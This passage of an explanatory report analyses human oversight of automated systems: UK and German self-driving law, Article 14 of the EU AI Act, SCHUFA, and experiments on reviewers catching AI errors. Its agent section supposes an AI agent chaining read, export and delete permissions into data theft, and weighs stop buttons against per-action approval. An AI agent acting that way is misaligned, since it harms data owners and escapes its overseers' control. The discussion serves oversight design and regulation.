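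This reply is convincing when the vehicle has stopped safely and the supervisor has clear images and enough time to decide. It does not cover a vehicle that drives into danger without recognising it, because the supervisor then receives no request to intervene. Calling that supervisor the person in charge would be misleading, since they were able to stop the vehicle but had been given no reason to do so.

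Germany does not yet have enough experience with driverless vehicles to show how well supervisors perform. In May 2026, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste reported that no Level 4 system was in use on a significant scale, although many cities were running public transport trials and some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis that year.

Section 1g requires keepers to store data that could eventually help, including transmission delay, available bandwidth, commands sent to the vehicle, and the number and times of approved manoeuvres. The KBA may give universities data that do not identify anyone, for use in research. But the Act's list has no separate entry for proposals that a supervisor rejected, what was on their screen, or how many other vehicles were waiting. A record of 1,000 approvals could come from a careful supervisor with an excellent vehicle or from one who approves every proposal.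 Operators could find out which by occasionally sending a simulated request that includes a dangerous proposal and seeing whether the supervisor rejects it.

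## The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024: immunity while the car drives

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers Great Britain, creates a role called the user-in-charge. This person must be in a position to take control, but commits no offence for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. German law, by contrast, treats the person in the driver's seat as the driver even while a Level 3 system is driving. Under the Act, if the car issues a transition demand and the user-in-charge has not taken over by the deadline, the immunity normally ends. A company is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives.

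The Act grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend law reforms. Their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), gives the reasons for the handover rules.

### Who is a user-in-charge

The government may authorise a car only if it passes the self-driving test, meaning it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 system therefore fails the test however well it drives, because it needs the driver to supervise it.

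Under section 46, a person is a user-in-charge only while the authorised feature is engaged and they are in the car, in position to control it but not controlling it. They are an ordinary driver before they engage the feature and after they take control.

*Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) sets out the immunity. It covers offences arising from how the car is driven, including its use of lights and signals. Examples are speeding, running a red light and dangerous driving. The immunity can also protect someone who has just taken over. Suppose the car hands over control when it is already too close to a lorry, and a collision follows a second later. The new driver is not guilty if the car's earlier driving led to the offence and they drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in that situation.

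### Duties that stay with the user

For other purposes, the Act treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that the user must stay awake and in the driving seat, hold a suitable licence and be within the alcohol and drug limits. They may look away from the road and use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when a transition demand begins. Using a mobile phone remains illegal, which makes sense because handheld devices slowed drivers in the takeover experiments.

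The Law Commissions also list insurance, roadworthiness, loading, children's seat belts and duties after an accident among the user's responsibilities. The user remains liable for unpaid tolls, and for where the car has stopped or parked if they choose to leave it there.

A new offence applies to users who engage the feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state, for example with a loose load on the roof. The danger must be one that would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when they engaged the feature, so a load that works loose later does not count. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if someone dies.

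A user who climbs into the back seat is no longer in position to take control, so they appear to lose the immunity while keeping the driver's duties. They may also commit the offence of using a vehicle with nobody in position to control it. That offence does not apply if a licensed operator oversees the journey and the feature is authorised to work without a user-in-charge.

### What a transition demand must do

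A transition demand under the Act gives the user a deadline. It calls on them to take control by the end of a transition period, which starts when the car issues the demand. If a feature relies on such demands, section 7 obliges the government to set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
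- the period is long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it;
- the car keeps driving autonomously, safely and legally throughout the period;
- the car alerts the user again when the period ends;
- the car deals safely with the situation if the user has not taken over.

The first requirement reflects the Law Commissions' view that a transition demand should use signals the user can see, hear and feel. About one person in six has a hearing impairment, which does not stop them from driving an ordinary car. Touch matters most for a deaf user who is looking away from the dashboard.

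The Law Commissions wanted the period to be long enough for the user to regain awareness of the situation, not just to reach the wheel. They regarded Regulation 157's ten seconds as a minimum for motorway lane keeping, but declined to recommend their own figure because the evidence was too uncertain. A review by the transport research organisation TRL had found no single accepted takeover time. The Commissions expected the company to justify its chosen period in a safety case, and the authority to issue guidance as evidence accumulated.

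The Act does not specify a number of seconds either. The Department for Transport has asked whether regulations should set a minimum, and whether the demand should vary with the situation or the user.

### A tyre blow-out and other disputed cases

The Law Commissions concluded that a car is not self-driving if its safety depends on the user responding to anything except a clear and timely transition demand. The Act is consistent with this, because its self-driving test rules out monitoring and its exceptions to the immunity include no equivalent of Germany's "obvious circumstances" duty.

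Under the SAE standard, by contrast, a Level 3 user should respond to a burst tyre without a transition demand, by turning on the hazard lights and pulling over. The Law Commissions thought this unrealistic. They pointed out that even fully attentive drivers often fail to control a car after a blow-out, and tend to panic and brake hard, which can make things worse. Someone absorbed in a film would probably do no better, so the Commissions considered the automated system better placed to handle a blow-out.

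They also cited 612 deaths in incidents involving tyre blow-outs in the United States in 2019. That figure shows that blow-outs are dangerous, but it leaves out drivers who stopped safely, so it doesn't show how often drivers cope with them. The better argument is that the system is already steering when the tyre bursts, whereas the user first has to work out what has happened.

French law requires the user of a Level 3 car to make way for emergency vehicles and obey traffic officers, and Australia's National Transport Commission has proposed that users stay vigilant for emergency vehicles and mechanical failures. A user who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. The Law Commissions objected to such duties mainly because lawmakers might base them on what the system cannot do instead of what a distracted person can, and so blame users for the system's failures. If the car cannot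 deal with an ambulance or a flood, it should detect this and issue a transition demand.

The Law Commissions accepted one example from the carmakers' trade body, the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders. In that example, a user should respond to a small fire inside the car because dealing with it is not part of the dynamic driving task.

A drawback of the British approach is that the immunity appears to protect users from driving offences even if they happen to look up, see danger ahead and do nothing, although they could take the wheel. A duty limited to dangers the user has actually seen would close this gap, but prosecutors would have to prove what the user saw, and users might feel safer from prosecution if they never looked up.

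### A missed demand, second by second

Suppose a user is watching a film on the built-in screen while the car drives along a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). The car detects roadworks it cannot handle and issues a transition demand. If the transition period is ten seconds, the car travels 313 metres in that time. The ten-second figure is an assumption because the regulations do not exist yet.

| Time from the demand | Who answers for the driving | What the car must do |
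|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | The company; the user is immune | Drive safely and legally with nobody watching |
| 0 to 10 seconds | The company; the user is still immune | Keep driving safely and legally while the demand continues |
| At 10 seconds | The user's immunity ends | Tell the user that the period is over |
| After 10 seconds | The user, and also the company while the feature is engaged | Deal safely with the missed demand, for example by stopping with its hazard lights on |

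If the car moves into the path of a motorcycle after six seconds, the user has not committed careless driving, even if they were ignoring the demand. A user who takes the wheel after two seconds becomes the driver and gives up the remaining eight seconds of protection. The Act therefore gives users a good reason to look around before taking over, which many participants in the takeover experiments failed to do. German law, which requires users to take over "without delay", has no such protected period.

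Suppose the user is still watching the blank screen after 14 seconds, and a van hits the car from behind as it brakes in its lane. Section 49 applies the law to the user as it would to a driver who behaved the same way, so a prosecutor could compare them to someone who ignores the road in an ordinary car. But the section does not attribute the car's movements to a user who did not cause them. The Department for Transport describes the liability more broadly, as covering the car's driving and any consequences of the user's failure to take over. A court may have to decide how far the liability extends.

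However, if the car fails to deal safely with the missed demand, for instance by driving on into the cones, and this breaches the authorisation requirements, the user regains the immunity for a resulting offence. The user only needs to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

On other points, the user must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, and that either the car had not issued a proper demand or the transition period had not ended. Much of the evidence will come from the car's recorder, which may not be precise enough to settle a dispute about a collision close to the deadline. The Law Commissions also noted that early systems might fail to register a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

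### The company's half of the bargain

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer. This entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test, and it must be reputable, financially sound and competent.

If the car does something that would be an offence by a human driver, it commits a "traffic infraction". The regulator does not have to show what anyone intended. It can then:

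- order the company to make similar infractions less likely;
- order it to compensate road users, even for inconvenience or annoyance;
- fine it, up to a maximum that regulations must set and may link to turnover;
- change, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

A single infraction is enough for any of these. Suspension is a powerful threat because an authorisation can cover every car of a type, so thousands of owners could lose the feature over one dangerous fault. An owner who could not reasonably have known about the suspension keeps the immunity.

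The criminal offences mainly concern companies that give the regulator false safety information or withhold information they must provide. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 14 if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consent to the original offence also commit it, and so can the person the company named as responsible for the information.

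A company that has been open with the regulator therefore faces no dangerous driving charge when its car kills someone, though a general offence such as corporate manslaughter might apply. The Law Commissions wanted regulators to find out what went wrong and use the findings to prevent further crashes. This is a good reason to punish concealment more severely than error, but a bereaved family may find it hard to accept that nobody committed a driving offence. The family can at least claim compensation without proving fault, because the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay directly when a listed car causes harm while driving itself.

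For cars that need no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. This responsibility is broader than the listed duties of Germany's technical supervisors.

### Blame when the time runs out

Respondents to the Law Commissions' consultation raised several objections relevant to the end of the immunity. A substantial minority thought a car should count as self-driving only if it could stop safely outside the active lanes after a missed transition demand. Some doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car unless given much more than ten seconds, because people tire when they are not driving and lose their skills as they drive less.

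The Law Commissions replied that requiring the car to stop outside the active lanes every time would be unrealistic, since some British motorways use the hard shoulder as a traffic lane. Instead, they proposed making the user responsible once the period ends and requiring the car to reduce the risk, at least by stopping in its lane with its hazard lights on. They also wanted companies to disclose how often users are likely to miss a demand.

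Making the user responsible should discourage people from ignoring a transition demand so they can finish a film. It is much less useful when someone is trying to respond but is confused, and the takeover experiments suggest that some people are consistently slow. The Act's exceptions do not mention a user who has fainted, so that person would have to rely on general criminal defences.

The Department for Transport partly answers this by saying that responsibility passes to the user only after a proper demand and enough time to regain awareness, and that the immunity can return if the car handles the missed demand unsafely. These conditions protect the user. Losing the immunity also does not make the user guilty, because the prosecution still has to prove an offence.

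But the answer depends on how regulators interpret "long enough". Section 7 requires that anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge be able to perceive the demand, but the transition period need only be long enough for "the user-in-charge". If regulators read this as a typical user, slower users will lose their immunity before they are ready to drive. A company also has a reason to prefer a short period, because its car then has to drive itself for less time after the demand.

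### No authorised cars yet

As of June 2026, the provisions on authorisation and the user-in-charge were not in force. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The roads minister published a draft that month and said the final version would go to Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The consultation closed on 9 September (*Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). No car can therefore have a user-in-charge in the Act's sense before 2027.

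The 2018 Act has its own list of self-driving cars. The government's page, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), still showed none in May 2026, and the government does not appear to have announced any since. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a car approved under Regulation 157 should qualify if its operational design domain includes the United Kingdom. The agency reviews each case and checks, among other things, whether the manufacturer has tested the system adequately in Great Britain and shown that it can follow British traffic rules. Listing a car would apply the 2018 Act's insurance rules to it, but the user-in-charge's immunity requires authorisation under the 2024 Act.

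Driverless taxis come under a separate part of the 2024 Act, on passenger service permits, which took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Popa (2026) in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but under ordinary private hire rules. A licensed driver sits at the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. When that service began, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that fully driverless passenger services had not yet launched anywhere in Europe.

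## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: the duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which under the Act means monitoring a system and being able to disregard, override or stop it. The article largely excludes cars but applies to software such as tools that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These tools usually have no equivalent of a transition demand, so the person overseeing them has to notice mistakes unprompted.

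The Act divides the work of oversight between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it, while a deployer uses the system under its own authority. For example, a company that sells a recruitment tool is a provider, and an employer that uses it to choose interviewees is a deployer.

A system can be high-risk because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring or asylum. It can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

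### Five paragraphs and five abilities

The first paragraph of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text, requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with the help of suitable interface tools. Under the second paragraph, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Approving every recommendation without reading it is arguably foreseeable misuse, so the provider should also design for reviewers who do this.

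Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a recruitment tool could block a rejection until a person has opened the application. The manual could instead tell the employer to have someone open every application, but the safeguard would then depend on staff having time to do so.

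The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

1. understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the system's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

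For decisions about people, the power to reverse an output is often more useful than the power to stop the system. Stopping a recruitment tool prevents further rankings but does not help a candidate who has already been rejected. Reversing the output can put that candidate back on the list, unless the employer has already hired someone else.

Article 14 does not explain what a safe state is. For a recruitment tool, it may mean that no more rejections go out and staff process the remaining applications by hand. For a smart insulin pump, switching off could itself endanger the patient. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory authority, uses such a pump as an example in its non-binding guide to human oversight. The guide calls for a means of immediate deactivation in every system and refers to a continuity plan for restoring the process it supported. The plan is as important as the means of deactivation,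 because a hospital with no other way of setting doses will be reluctant to switch the pump off.

Article 14 also does not specify what happens if the overseer does nothing. An automated car has to stop by itself if it gets no response to a transition demand, but nothing in the article expressly prevents a recruitment tool from continuing to reject candidates while its overseer is off sick.

### Two people for a biometric match

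The article's firmest rule, in its fifth paragraph, covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a camera with a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. If either of them rejects the match or does not respond, the deployer may not act on it.

The second check adds more when it is more independent of the first. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). But they may see the same blurred image and know that the system is confident, which makes them likely to make the same mistakes. If the second person always repeats the first one's answer, the pair still misses 20%. The paragraph requires separate verification but does not require hiding the first person's answer from the second.

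The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. When police search recorded footage in a criminal investigation, the European Commission's *Article 26* still generally requires them to get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They also may not use the system's output alone to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

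### What the deployer has to add

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, but may organise their own staff and resources.

According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, some deployers assume that an organisational chart is enough evidence of human oversight. A chart shows who holds the post, but not whether that person has time to do the job or is allowed to contradict a hiring manager. A junior recruiter with an override button still has little authority if reinstating a candidate requires a director's permission.

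The clearest duty to stop a system falls on the deployer as an organisation. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 places a duty on the individual overseer, so a reviewer who misses a bad recommendation breaches neither article, whereas a driver who misses a transition demand may face prosecution.

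### How much the wording demands

Article 14 requires the provider to deliver a system with which overseers are "enabled" to do the five things listed in Article 14(4). It does not require overseers to do them, or anyone to catch a mistake. The provider's duty also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider might argue, for example, that a tool that makes one recommendation at a time and then waits for a person does not need a stop button.

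The words "when technically feasible" apply to measures built into the system. If a provider cannot build in a reliable explanation of a complex model's scores, it may rely on training and instructions to help people interpret them. But Article 14(1) contains no such exception. The better reading is that a system does not comply if no combination of measures makes effective oversight possible, however difficult the technical problem is.

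The duty to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias is especially weak if read literally. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. They argue that the article requires oversight to be effective, so providers must also assess whether their warnings make people aware of the bias. To their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, so courts have little to compare it with.

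Article 14 also places this duty only on the provider, who designs the interface and writes the instructions. But the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, including workload and staff training. A reviewer who knows about automation bias can still give in to it when tired and facing a long queue. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26(2) as requiring deployers to address the causes they control, which is plausible but not stated in the text.

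A provider could also protect itself by making its tool mark every output as uncertain. Reviewers might then reject good recommendations, harming the deployer and the people it assesses. Article 14 does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to a shift of decision-making power to machines.

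Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that reviewers must catch, whereas UN Regulation 157 normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to take over.

### Why cars are largely outside the article

Article 14 does not apply directly to vehicles, although Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* includes them among the high-risk uses that require human oversight. Annex I divides product laws into two lists. Products under Section A, such as medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Section B contains the EU's laws on vehicles, aviation and some other sectors. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in those products from most of the Act, including Article 14, and leaves the requirements to sector law.

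The European Commission's *Article 109* links the EU's vehicle safety regulation back to the Act. When the Commission adopts implementing acts on AI safety components under the relevant article of that regulation, the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". This is weaker than a duty to comply, so the Commission could consider the requirement on automation bias and decide that gaze monitoring is enough. Article 109 also does not mention the UN regulations, which contain most of the rules on handovers.

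This arrangement makes sense because cars already have their own approval system, which specifies how a handover should work. A general duty of effective oversight would give manufacturers a second test for the same handover. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes the similar arrangement for aviation as respecting the sector's technical features and existing authorities. The drawback is that the Act's express requirement on automation bias does not bind makers of Level 2 cars, whose drivers have to supervise a system that seldom fails.

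The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B as well, but tied it more closely to the Act. The Commission must amend the machinery regulation to reflect the relevant high-risk requirements, and those amendments should apply by 2 August 2028.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it postponed both.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
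|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union explained the delay by pointing to late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities.

Some systems may be exempt for much longer. If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that model to private employers without complying with Article 14, and the employers would not have to comply with Article 26(2). For systems intended for public authorities, providers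 and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

This exemption spares providers from having to rebuild products they have already sold. But it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and then delay redesigns, including those that would improve oversight.

The Omnibus also weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support that understanding, but they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26(2) still requires overseers to have the necessary competence.

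By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where the product laws in Section A already give equal or better protection. It can then limit the corresponding requirements of the Act, so Article 14 may not apply in full to every medical device.

The Commission must also issue guidelines on several of the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 14 and 26. European standards bodies are writing a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, which AESIA described in December 2025 as still under development. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. If a standard required only warnings and buttons, a weak design that followed it would therefore be hard to challenge.

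### A recruitment tool designed in two ways

Suppose an employer receives 600 applications for one type of job. Its tool scores each application and recommends 60 people for interview. A human resources officer has four hours to oversee the process, or 24 seconds per application. If the officer checks only the recommended candidates, each gets four minutes, but nobody looks at the 540 rejected applications, which include any good candidate the tool wrongly rejected.

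The table compares a minimal design with one that gives the officer a better chance of correcting mistakes.

| Required ability | Minimal design | What an effective design adds |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | A manual that lists the tool's limits | Samples of rejected applications, and alerts when scores change for a group of applicants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the login screen | Practice with deliberately wrong recommendations, followed by feedback |
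| Interpret the output | A score from 0 to 100 with a short key | The main reasons for the score, and what would have changed it |
| Disregard, override or reverse | A button that rejects the recommendation | Power to reinstate a candidate without a manager's approval, and a delay before rejections go out |
| Stop | A switch that turns off the ranking | Staff and a plan for processing applications by hand |

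The effective design also needs more time. If the tool recommended 60 people, an officer with ten hours could spend five minutes on each of them and on each of 60 randomly chosen rejected candidates. The officer would probably find a common fault this way, but 480 applications would remain unread, so a candidate with an unusual problem might also need a way to ask for a review.

On paper, the minimal design covers all five abilities. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects compliance tests to range from checklists to experiments on oversight in particular settings. Its sample checklist includes whether the overseer has been told about overtrust and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. If an auditor accepted a short course as adequate training, the minimal design would pass.

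### How an authority could tell them apart

AESIA recommends that a system log both the action it proposed and the one the responsible person finally took. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check time stamps for signs of inattention. A run of approvals six seconds apart would be hard to reconcile with careful review.

The share of recommendations that the officer overrides is less informative, because a 1% rate may mean that the tool is excellent or that the officer barely checks its recommendations. AESIA's "forced error" mode can help distinguish the two. In a test environment, the tool is set to produce some wrong recommendations, and the deployer analyses how its reviewers respond.

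Suppose an authority had each employer test its reviewers on 20 wrong recommendations, and reviewers using the minimal design caught four while those using the effective design caught 16. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals for the true detection rates are wide, at about 8% to 42% and 58% to 92%. But they do not overlap, so even this small test would be strong evidence of a difference. The test must also include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 20 errors.

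People who know they are being tested may pay more attention than usual, so the results could be too favourable. AESIA nevertheless restricts the mode to test environments, because an error planted during live use could lead to a real error.

It may also be unclear which recommendations are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from Langer and colleagues in which a provider treats a tool as unfair if it selects women at less than 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The ratio is 75%, so the tool fails the test, but selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 100%. A reviewer might reasonably accept the list. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics, so the reviewer may have been exercising judgement, and an authority could not simply attribute the acceptance to automation bias.

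Records can also be too incomplete to reconstruct a decision. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on Futurium, the Commission's discussion platform, describes a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the organisation may not be able to show what the clinician saw or which version of the model produced the recommendation. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so some may lawfully have deleted them by then.

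The Act sets no threshold for effective oversight, so for now an authority that found a 20% detection rate would still have to argue that the oversight was ineffective. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert testimony, because one bad decision is rarely enough to prove that automation bias caused it.

### Should the law be more specific?

There are good reasons for a general law on AI to leave oversight open-ended. Laux and Ruschemeier, who criticise much of Article 14, accept that prescribing the same measures for every use would miss important differences in context. A doctor checking an insulin dose needs to examine a single decision. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal website In Principle, describes a system that decides on salary increases, where the overseers check only that the overall results stay within a set level of parity. This check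 can reveal a bias that no single decision would show, but it will miss an employee whose record the system has misread.

AESIA is stricter and usually recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses. It does not particularly recommend review after the event, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. Article 14 permits either approach if it is proportionate to the risk. This flexibility seems right, since a duty to review every decision could leave reviewers with seconds per case and nobody looking for patterns across cases.

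A commentary on Article 14 by the EU law scholar Melanie Fink, published in May 2026, offers a way to make the open wording more precise. According to the summary in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), it organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Fink warns that officials may be formally accountable for decisions they have neither the time nor the knowledge to influence, which sets them up for failure.

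Fink also argues that lawmakers and organisations should give people tasks they do well. She thinks people are not very good at checking whether a system's output is accurate, but can listen to the person affected. In the recruitment example, the employer might therefore gain more by having the officer hear objections from rejected candidates than reread 600 applications. A candidate may know that the tool has misread a foreign qualification, which the officer would be unlikely to notice in 24 seconds. However, this approach helps only people who complain.

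Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to update their measures as the evidence changed and consider other biases. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the best approach, but doubt that lawmakers would want to impose the cost of doing so for every high-risk system. A reasonable compromise would be to require such tests where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, and to accept a checklist elsewhere.

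Training alone is unlikely to be enough. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, told Andrews that there was still little literature on how to improve judges' use of AI advice, although judges have extensive training in judging cases.

Article 14 does not cover systems that avoid the high-risk category, however precisely it is worded. Providers can decide that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it does not replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a decision may still sway it through automation bias. The Digital Omnibus kept this self-assessment and simplified the related registration. Providers must still document their reasons before putting the system on the market.

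### SCHUFA and decisions that are automated in practice

A rejected loan applicant can challenge a lack of real human involvement without waiting until December 2027. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's consent.

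In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under the ruling, a decision can count as automated if the outcome depended decisively on the score, even if a responsible person could have decided otherwise.

Suppose a bank clerk has a clear display, training on automation bias and full power to override credit scores, but refuses nearly every applicant with a low score. The bank may have complied with its duties under the AI Act, yet the refusals could still count as automated decisions under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that compliance with the Act's oversight rules does not rule out a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

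The SCHUFA test comes closer to testing real control because it concerns what determined the outcome, whereas Article 14 concerns how the provider prepared the system for oversight. The SCHUFA test is also harder to apply. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision. Logs of both the system's proposal and the clerk's choice would help with both laws.

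### Stopping an AI agent

A stop button is most useful when a system acts slowly and its actions are reversible. AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email, files and payment systems, can act quickly and cause permanent effects. If an agent completes five actions a second and its overseer needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and stop it, it will have taken 150 actions by then. Stopping the agent does not recall emails it has already sent, and may leave the system in an unsafe state, for example with a transfer of records half finished.

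Article 14 applies to an AI agent only if the system is high-risk, so it would cover an agent that screens job applicants but not most coding assistants. The Digital Omnibus adds no oversight rule for agents. It mentions "Agentic AI" only in a new annex, in a list of technologies used to define what conformity assessment bodies are qualified to assess.

In *Article 14 at runtime* (Sirkkavaara and Wehrung, 2026), a discussion on Futurium, Henri Sirkkavaara argues that effective oversight of agents has to operate action by action. An agent may be allowed to read, export and delete data, and each action may look harmless, but together they can amount to theft. Sirkkavaara wants a system to permit each consequential action, refuse it or refer it to a person, and to record why. He also promotes his own software for doing this, and the text of Article 14 does not require it.

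Remy Wehrung replies that the first question should be why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. He also warns that human supervisors can become desensitised, and compares the proposal to reviewing every keystroke bank employees make. Sirkkavaara answers that banks already score every transaction automatically and refer only a small share to staff.

Removing an unnecessary permission is the more reliable safeguard, because it works even if nobody is watching. But an agent that handles refunds needs permission to make payments. For actions like these, requiring approval beforehand gives a person much more control than a stop button does afterwards.

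Approval is practical only if the deployer has enough staff. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each action it refers. If it refers 1% of them, the reviews take five hours a day. If it refers 5%, they take 25 hours, slightly more than three people can handle in eight-hour days. A deployer with only one reviewer would then have to refer fewer actions, accept a backlog or let the reviewer spend less time on each.

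Article 14 gives an authority some basis for demanding more than a stop button, because oversight must be commensurate with a system's risks and autonomy. If a high-risk agent could make irreversible decisions in seconds, its provider would struggle to show that a person could oversee it effectively with a stop button alone.

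## Oversight experiments: whether reviewers catch AI errors

Oversight duties such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act assume that a person who can override a system will do so when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. In most experiments, reviewers accept many wrong outputs and reject some correct ones. People usually decide better with an AI's help than alone, but often worse than the AI would by itself.

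### Two errors, and how they add up

A reviewer can accept a wrong output or override a correct one. Automation bias usually leads to the first error. The second may come from distrust of algorithms, the reviewer's own preferences or misjudgement. Lawmakers worry mostly about reviewers accepting wrong outputs, but overriding correct ones can do more damage, because a good system produces far more correct outputs than wrong ones.

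*EduPanel* (2026) provides realistic rates for how often reviewers disagree with wrong and correct AI outputs. The researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts check the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Suppose a reviewer with the same rates checks 1,000 yes-or-no decisions by a system that is right 90% of the time, and reverses every decision they disagree with.

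| | System was right | System was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 900 | 100 |
| Decisions the reviewer reverses | 90 | 44 |
| Errors after review | 90 | 56 |

The system alone would have made 100 errors, but after review there are 146, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85.4%. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs overridden

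At these rates, the reviewer improves results only if the system is wrong more than 18.5% of the time, and makes them worse if it is wrong less often. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, a reviewer who catches 44% of its errors must override fewer than 0.9% of its correct outputs to improve results.

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they often aren't. Finding one missed cancer may justify a few unnecessary follow-up scans. The calculation also assumes that reviewers act on their doubts, but the experts in *EduPanel* often didn't. They revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, and 17% after seeing a correct output.

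### Professionals advised by a discriminatory AI

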